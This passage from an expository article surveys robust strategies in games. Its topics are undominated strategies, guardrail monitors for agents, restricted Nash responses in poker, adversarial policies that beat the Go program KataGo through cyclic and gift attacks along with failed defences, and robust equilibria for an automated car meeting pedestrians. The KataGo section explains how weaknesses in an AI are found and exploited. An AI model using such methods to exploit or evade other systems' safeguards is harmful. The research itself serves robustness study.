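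When only success counts, every winning strategy is undominated. When a lower cost is also better, one winning strategy can dominate another with the same worst-case cost because it sometimes costs less. Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian (2024), in *Beyond Winning Strategies*, also show that an undominated strategy can risk failure even when success could be guaranteed. In one of their games, an undominated strategy reaches the goal at a cost of 1 if the other agent helps but may otherwise never reach it, while another undominated strategy is certain to reach it at a cost of at most 10. They therefore look for undominated strategies that also guarantee reaching the goal whenever that is possible.

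### When the stated goal is wrong or a component is faulty

Whether a strategy is dominated depends on the player's goal. If Adam is not hostile to Eve but his true goal is to remain in state 2, perhaps because moving uses energy, then staying there is a winning strategy for him, and Eve's plan fails. Her calculation was correct, but she attributed the wrong goal to him.

A faulty component can cause the same damage even when its stated goal is right. Suppose the driver acts in odd rounds and the scheduler in even ones. The driver requests task 2 in round 1, so the scheduler must run it in round 4. In round 3, because of a bug, the driver requests both tasks. Task 2 must now run again in round 6, and task 1 must run in round 4 or round 6, but both rounds are taken. This one early request makes the scheduler's goal impossible. In Brenguier and colleagues' solution, the scheduler may behave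 arbitrarily once it can no longer meet its specification, because under a win-or-lose goal one missed deadline counts as the same failure as a complete breakdown. Other faults are harmless, such as a crash that stops the driver from making requests, because the scheduler then has no new deadlines to miss.

De Giacomo and colleagues propose monitors, which they call guardrails, to detect such breaches. A monitor compares an agent's past moves with its set of permitted strategies and raises an alarm as soon as no permitted strategy could have produced them. Building the monitor takes a lot of computation, but running it takes time proportional to the length of the history. The monitor would identify the driver's request in round 3 as the breach. By then the scheduler's goal would already be lost, so the monitor would help assign responsibility and prevent a repeat but would not restore the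 guarantee.

Their main example is a travel expense process. A traveller who wants a claim approved can file it as customer-facing, in which case an expense handler checks the documents, or as internal, in which case a manager decides. De Giacomo and colleagues assume that each agent plays an undominated strategy given that the others do the same, which means removing dominated strategies repeatedly until none are left. Brenguier and colleagues remove them only once. The traveller therefore files poorly documented claims as internal, because the handler has no reason to let weak claims proceed, while the manager might approve them. This is the traveller's best effort, but it doesn't guarantee approval, because the manager can refuse. The analysis also lets the designer find this loophole in the process before anyone uses it.

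### Agents whose goals nobody knows

A designer who cannot state the others' goals can instead ask how little a program needs to assume about them. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (Brenguier, 2016) identifies the weakest assumptions under which a correct controller exists. Depending on the kind of assumption allowed, these correspond to the controller's undominated strategies or to related types of strategy. The resulting admissible set is as large as the task permits, but the method gives no evidence that the environment will stay inside it.

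Muvvala and Lahijanian (2024), in *Admissibility Over Winning*, consider it unrealistic to assume that a robot working beside a person knows the person's goal or that the person plays well, so they allow for everything the person can do. The robot plays only undominated strategies itself but does not assume that the person does. If it can guarantee that the task is completed, it does so while taking advantage of any help. If it cannot, it avoids moves that would make the task impossible. If it cannot do that either, it assumes that the person will not always do the worst thing possible.

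Muvvala and colleagues tested the idea on a robot arm that builds an arch from blocks while a person can put any block back. No strategy guarantees an arch, and the robot keeps trying. For the top, one type of undominated strategy also chooses a box rather than a cylinder, which takes twice as much energy to move. In a grid where the robot must reach a square without meeting another agent, a budget of 5 steps is enough only if the other agent cooperates. With 12 steps, the robot can take a longer route and arrive whatever the other agent does.

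Krishna and colleagues let the program learn how its environment behaves. Before deployment, an algorithm prepares one strategy for each subset of doors that might keep opening. Each strategy visits as many rooms as its subset allows without blocking any door. While the vacuum robot runs, monitors estimate which doors keep opening, and the robot picks among the prepared strategies at random, with probabilities based on these estimates. With probability 1, it eventually always uses the best strategy for the doors that do keep opening. This took a few hundred steps in the benchmarks, but in theory it can take exponentially long.

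The proof requires that the same doors keep opening however the robot moves, as long as it blocks none, and that each of them reopens within some fixed time. A person who shuts a door whenever the robot approaches is therefore outside the admissible set. The result also concerns only the long run and gives no lower bound on the number of rooms the robot cleans while it is learning.

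## Poker and Go programs: protection against every legal strategy

In two-player poker and Go, the admissible set can contain every strategy that the rules allow, because both games are zero-sum and each has a value that a player can secure on average whatever the opponent does. A player does not have to estimate how the opponent will behave or what it wants, and the opponent can leave the set only by cheating, for instance by looking at the other player's cards. Driving rules and methods for building software, by contrast, leave some behaviour out of the set, because no useful strategy is safe against every possible behaviour.

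In small versions of poker, a computer can calculate exactly how much a strategy could lose in the worst case. The main drawback of a safe strategy is that it earns little from weak opponents. In Go, this calculation is far too large, and programs that play much better than humans on average lose almost every game to certain opponents that amateurs can beat.

### Exploitability

The exploitability of a strategy is the amount by which its guarantee falls short of the value of the game:

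exploitability = value of the game − lowest expected payoff against any legal strategy

If the loser of each round of rock-paper-scissors gives the winner 1 point, the value of the game is 0. Choosing each move with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against every strategy, so its exploitability is 0. Always choosing paper loses 1 point a round to an opponent who always chooses scissors, so its exploitability is 1.

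Every equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game has an exploitability of 0. In an equilibrium, the opponent earns as much as possible against the player's strategy. Because the game is zero-sum, the player would earn at least as much if the opponent switched to any other strategy.

This argument fails if the opponent's gain is not the player's loss, as in the stag hunt, or if the game has more than two players. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy guarantees nothing if the others follow a different equilibrium or none, as Ganzfried and Sun (2016) point out in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*. They mention a program for three-player poker that performed well in practice without any such guarantee.

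The guaranteed minimum is an average, so luck can keep actual results above or below it for many hands. Poker researchers measure winnings in millibets per hand, where a millibet is a thousandth of the small fixed bet. According to *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007), a player who is 10 millibets per hand better than another needs more than a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead.

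### What the floor costs against weak opponents

An equilibrium strategy protects a player against a perfect opponent but does not adapt to a bad one. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move equally often only breaks even on average against somebody who always plays rock, while always playing paper wins every round.

Johanson and his colleagues measured this loss in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They recorded millions of hands played by each of seven poker programs, built a model of each program from how often it chose each action, and computed a best response to the model. The full game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, so they did this in a simplified version with about 6.5 billion states, which treats similar hands as identical.

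One of the programs, A60, was a failed experiment. A near-equilibrium program won 93 millibets per hand from it, but the best response to it won 2,170. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750. However, the best response to A60 lost to all seven of the other programs it played, including the near-equilibrium one, which won 620 millibets per hand from it.

### Restricted Nash responses

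Johanson and colleagues wanted a strategy that profits from an opponent's suspected weakness without losing heavily if the suspicion is wrong. They changed the game so that the opponent must follow a model of its suspected play with probability *p* and may play anything otherwise. The player doesn't learn which case applies. An equilibrium of this modified game gives the player a restricted Nash response to the model. This response is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when *p* is 0 and a best response to the model when *p* is 1.

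Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work this out by hand. Suppose the model is an opponent who always plays rock. If *p* is below 1/3, the opponent can use its free choices to make all three moves equally likely overall, and the player can do no better than the even mix. If *p* is between 1/3 and 2/3, rock remains too common for that. The player then never plays scissors and plays paper twice as often as rock, which makes paper and scissors equally good replies for the opponent. If *p* is above 2/3, the player always plays paper.

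| Value of *p* | Player's response | Average win against constant rock | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | even mix | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| above 2/3 | always paper | 1 | 1 |

The middle row keeps two thirds of the possible profit with one third of the possible exposure. A cruder compromise is to play paper with probability 2/3 in each round and the even mix otherwise. That also wins 0.67 a round against rock, but it loses 0.67 to scissors, twice as much as the restricted response, because it sometimes plays scissors itself.

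Johanson and colleagues prove that a restricted response is always an efficient compromise in this sense. If its exploitability is ε, then no strategy with exploitability of ε or less does better against the model. In the free part of the modified opponent's play, the opponent does as much damage as it can, so the restricted response earns the value of the game minus ε. Any strategy that is at least as safe earns at least that much there. If such a strategy also earned more against the model, it would earn more in the modified game as a whole, and the restricted response would not be part of an equilibrium of that game.

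Other researchers had already proposed choosing the best response among strategies with bounded loss, but could not compute it for games larger than rock-paper-scissors. Finding a restricted response only requires computing an ordinary equilibrium of a modified game, which took less than a day on a 2007 processor.

Johanson and colleagues set *p* separately for each opponent so that the exploitability came to about 100 millibets per hand. The results for the responses to A60, in millibets per hand, were:

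| Strategy | Against A60 | Worst result against any of the eight programs | Average over the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium | 93 | 0 | 56 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | −45 | 78 |
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |

The restricted response won about six times as much from A60 as the near-equilibrium program did, but only about a quarter of the most that could be won. Its advantage was greater against opponents that nobody had modelled. Johanson and colleagues built one adaptive player that switched among four restricted responses and another that switched among four best responses, then tested both against two competition programs that had not been used to prepare them. The player with restricted responses did better than the near-equilibrium program, and the player with best responses did badly.

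The 100-millibet limit applied in the simplified game. Exploitability in real hold'em can be higher, because a real opponent can make distinctions that the simplified game ignores. Measuring exploitability exactly requires computing a best response in the full game, which conventionally takes a pass through the whole game tree, as Johanson, Waugh and colleagues explain in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011).

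Ganzfried and Sun think it too cautious to assume that an opponent who departs from the model will play the most damaging strategy possible. They prefer to protect against opponents close to the model, and they show that any strategy's payoff changes little across such opponents. Let M be the largest absolute payoff and N the number of the opponent's actions. If the model's probability for each action is off by less than ε/(M·N), the expected payoff differs from the prediction by at most ε. In rock-paper-scissors, errors below 0.033 in each probability lower the expected payoff by at most 0.1 a round. This guarantee requires the model to be nearly right, whereas the limit on a restricted response's exploitability holds even if the model is entirely wrong.

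### Safe equilibrium: the same idea outside zero-sum games

Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, extends the mixture of predictable and hostile play to games that are not zero-sum. The opponent plays a best response with probability 1 − ε and, with probability ε, the strategy that is worst for the player. The player plays a best response to this mixture. The general definition also lets the opponent assign some probability to hostile play by the player.

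In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent's best response is also its most hostile strategy, so a safe equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the two strategies can differ. Ganzfried allows that an opponent may depart from a best response without being foolish, because it may value the outcomes differently from what the player supposes or may have computed a different equilibrium.

His first example is the game of Chicken. Two drivers approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10. In one equilibrium, each swerves with probability 0.9 and expects −0.1. That strategy guarantees only −1.9, its expected payoff if the other driver always goes straight. Always swerving guarantees −1.

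If the other driver is hostile with a probability below 0.1, the player's safe equilibrium strategy is still to swerve with probability 0.9. Above 0.1, it is to always swerve. In other games, the safe strategy can be neither the equilibrium strategy nor the security strategy. This happens in Ganzfried's example of a guard choosing which of three targets to defend when ε lies between 0.314 and 0.569.

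When only the opponent's rationality is in doubt, the player's strategy maximises the worst-case payoff over all strategies in which the opponent plays the predicted best response with probability 1 − ε and anything otherwise. Ann's calculation in the stag hunt has the same form, with Bob hunting hare instead of stag with probability up to ε. The guarantee therefore depends on correctly predicting the rational part of the opponent's play. In Chicken with ε = 0.05, a rational opponent is predicted to go straight about 5% of the time. An equally rational opponent who expects the player to give way will always go straight, and the player's expected payoff falls from −0.1 to −1.9.

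Safe equilibria always exist, but in general games they are at least as hard to compute as Nash equilibria, for which most researchers believe there is no efficient algorithm. Efficient algorithms do exist for two-player zero-sum games. Ganzfried's exact method took less than a second on average for two players with 20 actions each, but nearly eight minutes for three players with five actions each.

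### Checking a strategy before playing it

A restricted response needs a model of the opponent, and a program usually has to build one while it plays. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, designed a poker program that learns about its opponent in this way but does not rely on the model for its safety. They tested it mainly on Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. The program starts with an equilibrium strategy and reconsiders it at six points during a match of 800 hands:

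1. **It measures the opponent's habits.** The program groups similar situations, such as holding a particular card when facing a raise, and counts how often the opponent takes each action in each group. Around each of these 30 frequencies it calculates a confidence interval. The intervals are wide enough that, with 95% probability, all of them contain the true frequencies throughout the match, however often the program looks. An action counts as a deviation only if its whole interval lies more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency.
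2. **It builds a cautious model.** For each confirmed deviation, the program assumes the smallest size that the interval allows. If the opponent should raise 10% of the time and the interval runs from 25% to 55%, the model moves the frequency up by 15 percentage points. Everywhere else, the model plays the equilibrium strategy.
3. **It computes a restricted response.** The imagined opponent follows the model with weight *p* at each decision and plays freely otherwise. The program can choose among seven values of *p* from 0 to 0.9.
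4. **It checks the worst case.** The program computes a best response to the complete new strategy, going through the whole game tree, and so learns the strategy's exploitability. It plays the strategy only if this is no more than a fixed budget, usually 0.15 chips per hand. If the strategy costs too much, the program tries a smaller *p*. If there is room in the budget, it tries up to two larger values.

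In every hand, the program is therefore guaranteed an expected payoff of at least the value of the game minus the budget. This holds against any opponent, including one that knows the program's strategy and changes its own play in response.

Let v be the value of the game to the program and −v its value to the opponent. Let B be the exploitability found in step 4. By definition, no opponent strategy wins more than −v + B on average. The program loses what the opponent wins, so it receives at least v − B on average, and the check ensured that B is within the budget. This proof does not use the model, so a wrong model can reduce the program's profit but cannot lower this minimum. Li and Huang compute the value of the game only approximately, so any error in that number must be added to the budget.

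#### How much the program earned

Li and Huang first tested restricted responses with a perfect model. Against an opponent that called far too often, the response with *p* = 0.5 gained 46% as much as the best response and was 6% as exploitable. The trade-off varied widely between opponents. Against one that was close to equilibrium, a restricted response within the budget gained almost nothing, and the full best response was the most exploitable of all those tested.

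They then compared six methods against 24 scripted opponents. Half of the opponents made one or two glaring mistakes, and the other half made small errors across all their decisions. The gains below are in chips per hand above what an equilibrium strategy earns, averaged over the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Gain | Highest exploitability of any strategy played |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 0 | about 0 |
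| Yes-or-no rule | 0.034 | no limit |
| Coin toss between best response and equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's program | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The yes-or-no rule occasionally tries an exploit and switches to a full best response once its winnings confirm that the exploit is profitable. Li and Huang's program gained 6.2 times as much as this rule. Against opponents with small, scattered errors, the rule never switched, but its trials kept reducing its payoff. The coin toss used the same model as Li and Huang's program and gained slightly more, but one of its strategies was 13.6 times over the budget. The coin toss has the same flaw as the biased coin in rock-paper-scissors.

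Most of the improvement comes from using restricted responses at all. Fixing *p* at 0.5 gave nearly the same gain and happened to stay within the budget, but a fixed value doesn't guarantee that in advance. In a smaller comparison, *p* = 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65%. The table also shows that a budget of 0.15 limited the program to less than a fifth of what it would have earned with perfect knowledge of the opponent.

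To test the floor, Li and Huang used opponents that adapt. One computed a new best response whenever the program changed its strategy. In that opponent's best hand, the program lost 0.0633 chips on average, exactly the exploitability it had calculated. Another opponent played weakly until the program tried to exploit it, then began exploiting the program. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand to this opponent, while a version without a budget lost 1.25. In all 36,000 audited hands of Leduc, a larger Leduc game and the bluffing game Liar's Dice, the expected loss stayed within the calculated limit, allowing for a numerical tolerance of 0.005 chips. Since the guarantee follows from a proof, these audits mainly show that the software implements the method correctly.

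In Leduc, the check takes about 3 milliseconds, while computing the restricted response takes more than 6 seconds. But the check requires a game small enough to search completely, and Leduc has only 288 distinct decision situations. Full-scale poker would need a reliable upper bound on exploitability instead of the exact figure, and Li and Huang leave that bound to future work.

### What observed play can show about a rival

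A player who sees only an opponent's actions cannot directly observe the probabilities behind them. In rock-paper-scissors, a single choice of paper is consistent with every strategy that sometimes plays paper. Poker players have even less information, because an opponent's cards often stay hidden after a fold, so they may not know what situation the opponent was in. After enough rounds, statistical tests can still show that an opponent is probably not playing a given strategy.

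Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, test whether repeated play fits an equilibrium. For each player and each action, an imaginary gambler bets that the player would have earned more by always taking that action. If the players are in equilibrium, none of these bets makes money on average. An observer raises the alarm when any gambler's fortune, which starts at 1, reaches the total number of actions divided by the acceptable probability of a false alarm. This probability covers all rounds together, so the observer can check after every round without increasing it.

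For rock-paper-scissors with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the threshold is 6/0.05 = 120. If payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a player could gain 0.1 a round by switching to another action, detection provably takes at most about 10,700 rounds on average. For a possible gain of 0.2, the limit is about 2,500 rounds. Arbitrarily small deviations could escape detection forever, so the detection guarantee applies only to deviations above some minimum size.

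The alarm does not identify who departed from the equilibrium. If one player always plays rock and the other keeps to the even mix, the rock player could not earn more with any other move. The other player could have earned more by playing paper, so the alarm concerns the player who kept to the equilibrium. The test also assumes that every round is an independent draw from the same strategies, which is false if a rival changes plans halfway through.

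*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when players use such tests to enforce an agreement. The players agree on mixed strategies, watch one another's actions, and punish permanently once a test finds enough evidence of a breach. A test that runs continuously can limit the probability of ever punishing an innocent player, but this result covers only rivals who deviate in the same way every round. A test on separate blocks of rounds covers any pattern of deviation and gives a stronger form of equilibrium, but it no longer limits false punishment over the whole game. If each block carried a 1% risk of a false alarm, the risk would reach 63% after 100 blocks.

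Li and Huang also found that evidence accumulates slowly. Detecting that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires about a thousand observations, but an 800-hand match supplied only 40 to 155 per group of situations. With one version of their test, they confirmed deviations in only 1 of the 12 opponents with scattered errors after 800 hands, and in 7 after 5,000. Evidence is even harder to gather in rare situations. Three opponents in the larger Leduc game made mistakes worth about 1.3 chips per hand to a perfect exploiter, but only in a situation that seldom came up, and the program gained nothing from those mistakes.

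Observed play can therefore show that a rival's past actions are unlikely under a particular fixed strategy. The absence of an alarm does not show that the rival is following that strategy, and no amount of past data shows what the rival will do next. Ganzfried and Sun list ordinary ways a model goes out of date: an opponent may improve, adapt, or deliberately play timidly at first to profit from the response. The opponent that posed as a weak player in Li and Huang's audit used this last tactic. The program's evidence about the opponent's past play was correct, and only the budget kept the program's losses small.

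### Go: superhuman play without a floor

Go has no hidden information and no chance, so some optimal strategy guarantees a player the value of the game. In practice, nobody can compute that strategy or a best response to a given program. The strongest programs learn by playing against copies of themselves. A neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program considers before each move.

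This training makes a program strong against opponents that play as it does. The training does not search for the strategy that would hurt the program most, or estimate how exploitable the program is. An opponent may use any legal strategy, but the program has practised against only a small fraction of them.

Researchers looked for the missing strategies by training a second program, an adversary, only to beat KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program. KataGo's network stayed fixed while the adversary learned. The researchers could query the network on any position but did not use its internal parameters. Match records on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, show that the adversary won 97.3% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 visits per move. KataGo plays better than any human even with far less search.

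The adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by leading it to form a ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. Good human players recognise the danger easily, but KataGo fails to defend the ring in time. The researchers call this a cyclic attack. An earlier attack induced KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while its opponent was ahead. A simple rule against early passing blocked that attack, but the cyclic adversary still won 95.7% of games against KataGo with the rule added.

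Such a win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability. If each side plays each colour equally often, an optimal player wins at least half the points on average. KataGo won 2.7%, so its exploitability was at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. A failed attack would not give a comparable upper bound, because a better attack might exist. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), this method and another that learns a best response to a given program both depend on tree search, which takes so much computation that it limits how many attacks researchers can try.

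### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether three defences could protect a Go program. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, since an attacker would do the same.

The first defence was already part of KataGo's training. From December 2022, its developer started a small share of the training games from positions that resembled the cyclic attack. Later versions never lost to the original adversary, but new adversaries beat them. One used a different trick, which Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and counts on capturing one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, so a dead group of the adversary's stones comes back to life. The gift attack won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version at 512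 visits, after training that took 6% of the computing power used for KataGo. It became less effective when KataGo searched more.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds, each time training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's neural network, which processes the board in local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained this program from scratch to roughly the level of top professionals.

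| Defended program | Win rate of attacks it had faced, or of the original attack | Win rate of newly trained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 91% with the gift attack (512 visits); 65% with a cyclic attack (4,096 visits) |
| KataGo, May 2024, with both of those attacks added to its training | not given | 56% with a larger cyclic attack (65,536 visits) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | a few per cent | 42% for the last adversary (65,536 visits); 81% for a separate one (512 visits), falling to 4% at 4,096 visits |
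| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% with a cyclic attack (65,536 visits) |

The defences did make attacks require more computing, and after nine rounds one new adversary almost stopped winning when KataGo searched more deeply. But every defended program still lost a large share of its games to some new attack. Defending against a known attack was easy, but changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it was often enough to create a new one. A human expert could also carry out several of the attacks by hand.

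The vision transformer also failed, so the weakness is not limited to networks that work with local patches. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that faces only its own style of play may never learn to judge unusual groups. They suggest training against a wider population of opponents, or using methods that aim at an equilibrium, as researchers have done for poker and the board game Stratego. Another proposal is to keep updating the program while attackers search for a weakness.

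### Developments since the 2024 study

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tested a network that alternates local processing with transformer layers. On 24 games taken from the original cyclic attack, the attack's success rate was 23.91% against this hybrid, compared with 70.44% against a network that used only local processing. The researchers did not train a new adversary against the hybrid. Every defence in Tseng and colleagues' experiments failed that test, so the improvement is not evidence of a guaranteed minimum payoff.

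강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game to KataGo but won the match 2–1 on 21 July 2026. He won the deciding game by 11.5 points. Three games against one opponent provide little evidence about KataGo's worst case, much less than the adversaries had already provided.

In August, the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that players can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be hopeless. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that he said people discovered the weakness by setting very weak programs against strong ones. Humans then learned to play the same kind of chaotic moves, he said, and could win even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. His account fits the finding that a human expert can reproduce the attacks, although a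 livestream remark is weaker evidence than recorded games. Ke also said that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the weakness at the time. The original cyclic attack works against several other programs trained by similar methods, but nobody has published a test of it against AlphaGo.

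## A car and pedestrians: protection against behaviour close to an equilibrium

Poker and Go are zero-sum, so a player can prepare for every legal strategy and give up nothing against a perfect opponent. On the road, the same caution causes delays. An automated car approaching a family at the kerb must stop to protect itself against anything the family might do, and if the family is just as cautious, both will wait.

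Lanzetti and colleagues compromise between this and trusting a prediction by placing admissible sets around an equilibrium. The game determines the centre of each set and only the size has to come from outside it, whereas someone had to choose every limit in the driving rules.

### The crossing game

The example has two players: an automated car, and a father and daughter who want to cross the road. The car can keep its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. The table comes from slides that Lanzetti and colleagues published in March 2026. Each cell lists the car's payoff first.

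| | Family waits | Family crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its speed | 10, −1 | −50, −100 |
| Car slows down | 9, −1 | −5, −10 |
| Car stops | 0, −1 | 0, 10 |

If a pedestrian crosses in front of a car that has only slowed down, the two still collide, but less severely, because the car can take emergency action.

The game has three Nash equilibria. In one, the car keeps its speed and the family waits. In another, the car stops and the family crosses. In the third, the car slows down with probability 0.55 and stops otherwise, while the family crosses with probability 9/14, or about 0.64.

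The car does best in the first equilibrium, but it is fragile. If the family crosses with probability *q*, a car that keeps its speed gets 10 − 60*q* on average. This falls to zero when the family crosses one time in six, and each crossing gives the car −50 and the family −100. The second equilibrium is fragile for the family, because the car's sensors may fail to detect them. If the car drives on at full speed one time in ten, the family gets 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average from crossing, which is no better than waiting. In the third equilibrium, the car gets 0 on average, and less if the family crosses more often than predicted, so it might as well stop.

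Security strategies avoid these risks, but if both sides use them, neither moves. The car stops, which guarantees it 0, and the family waits, which guarantees it −1.

If the car slowed down and the family waited, the payoffs would be 9 and −1. The car would do much better than in the standstill, and the family would do no worse. Yet this is not a Nash equilibrium, because if the family waits, the car can get 10 by keeping its speed. It isn't a pair of security strategies either, because slowing down can give the car −5.

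### Strategically robust equilibrium

A profile is a strategically robust equilibrium with robustness level ε if each player's strategy has the highest possible floor against all behaviour of the others within distance ε of their strategies in that same profile. Write p₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except player *i*, and B(p₋ᵢ, ε) for the set of behaviours within distance ε of them. Player *i*'s strategy must then be the *p* that maximises

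min over σ in B(p₋ᵢ, ε) of Uᵢ(*p*, σ)

At ε = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and when ε is large enough, each player uses a security strategy.

Suppose the predicted profile has the family waiting. The family has only two actions, so the set contains every strategy in which it crosses with probability up to ε. The car's floors are:

| ε | Keep speed | Slow down | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
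| 0.02 | 8.8 | 8.72 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 4 | 7.6 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −20 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.70 | −32 | −0.8 | 0 |

Keeping speed guarantees 10 − 60ε and slowing down guarantees 9 − 14ε, so slowing down is better once ε exceeds 1/46, or about 0.022. Stopping becomes better than slowing down once ε exceeds 9/14, or about 0.643. For an equilibrium, the family must also be willing to wait. If the car only slows down, the family loses at least 10 by crossing. If the car stops, crossing is still too risky at such high values of ε, because the family's admissible set includes the car driving on.

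For the same reason, the equilibrium in which the car stops and the family crosses lasts only until ε = 0.1, when the family's set comes to include a one-in-ten chance that the car drives at full speed. The mixed equilibrium disappears at the same point. Until then, the car's probability of stopping in the mixed equilibrium is 0.45 + 5.5ε. It rises with ε because the family needs a better chance that the car will stop to make up for the added risk.

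Lanzetti and colleagues computed the equilibria numerically and report slightly higher thresholds. The keep-speed equilibrium disappears at ε = 0.03, slowing down while the family waits is the only equilibrium from 0.11 to 0.65, and stopping replaces it at 0.66. The method therefore gives the same single answer for more than half of the possible values of ε, so a designer would not need to decide between 0.2 and 0.5.

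They consider this the natural solution and suggest that most human drivers would choose it, but did not test this. The width of the range also depends on the payoffs. If a low-speed collision reduced the car's payoff by 20 instead of 5, slowing down would be the only equilibrium from 0.1 to about 0.31.

### Distance as the cost of moving probability

When a player has more than two actions, "within distance ε" needs a definition. Lanzetti and colleagues take one from optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that studies the most efficient way to move material from one arrangement to another. Here the material is probability, which a mixed strategy spreads over the actions. Moving a unit of probability from action *a* to action *b* adds d(*a*, *b*) to a total, and the distance between two strategies is the smallest total that turns one into the other.

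The designer chooses d, the distance between each pair of actions. If all different actions are one unit apart, the distance between two strategies is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other, which statisticians call the total variation distance. The thresholds above use this distance, as does Ann's range of possible desertion rates in the stag hunt.

Other costs can reflect that some deviations are larger than others. Suppose it costs one unit to move probability from stopping to slowing down, one unit from slowing down to full speed, and two units from stopping to full speed. A budget of 0.1 can now move only 0.05 of probability from stopping to full speed. The family can therefore rely on the car stopping until ε = 0.2 instead of 0.1, and slowing down is the only equilibrium from 0.2 onwards. Which costs are better depends on why a car fails to stop. A car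 that brakes late will probably be moving slowly, whereas one that never detects the family will still be at full speed.

Limiting deviations by their Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two probability distributions differ, would not protect the car. The divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new probabilities and the predicted ones, so it is infinite if the new strategy uses an action whose predicted probability is zero. If the family is predicted to wait with certainty, any finite limit on the divergence therefore excludes every strategy in which it might cross.

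Lanzetti and colleagues reject two other ways to define the set of possible strategies. The first admits all strategies that share certain averages with the prediction. Many strategies can have the same averages, so this set doesn't shrink to the prediction alone and can't reproduce a Nash equilibrium. The second admits only deviations of a specific form, such as a shift towards choosing at random, which they consider too narrow and poorly motivated.

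With three or more players, the set also contains correlated deviations, in which the others depart from the prediction together. Suppose the car meets two pedestrians and the predicted profile has both waiting. If any two different combinations of their actions are one unit apart, ε = 0.1 allows a 10% chance that both step out at once. If each deviated independently with probability 0.1, that chance would be 1%. Restricting the set to independent deviations would also make the floor harder to compute, because the calculation would involve products of the pedestrians' probabilities.

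### From a limit to a price

The set contains infinitely many strategies, so a player can't check them one by one. A standard result in optimisation, known as duality, gives the floor in another form:

floor(*p*) = max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −λε + average over *a* of min over *b* of ( U(*p*, *b*) + λ·d(*a*, *b*) ) ]

Here *a* is the action that the others take in the predicted profile. An imagined adversary may replace it with any action *b* that hurts the player more, but each unit of distance between *a* and *b* adds λ to the player's payoff. The player gives up λε in exchange, and chooses the deviation penalty λ that makes the floor highest.

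For a car that slows down, the predicted action is waiting. The car gets 9 if the adversary leaves that action alone and −5 + λ if it substitutes crossing. When λ is below 14, the adversary substitutes, and the floor is −5 + λ − λε, which rises with λ. When λ is above 14, the adversary does nothing, and the floor is 9 − λε, which falls with λ. The best λ is therefore 14, which gives a floor of 9 − 14ε, as in the direct calculation. For a car that keeps its speed, the best λ is 60. In both cases, the best λ is how much the floor drops for each unit of ε, so it measures how exposed the strategy is.

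*Nash Equilibria, Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shafiee, Aolaritei and Dörfler, 2025) studies the same kind of adversary in problems with a single decision maker, where the adversary changes a reference distribution of uncertain quantities instead of another player's strategy.

A player could also fix λ in advance and do without ε. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, explains that a worst case over a set treats every member equally and ignores everything outside it, whereas a penalty can allow every possibility and be larger for the implausible ones. In Formenti's "robust Nash equilibrium", each action that a player uses must remain optimal when an adversary can depart from the correct prediction, subject to a penalty. The model describes large populations whose members hold beliefs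 about one another's play instead of randomising, so each action has to be worthwhile on its own.

### Existence and computation

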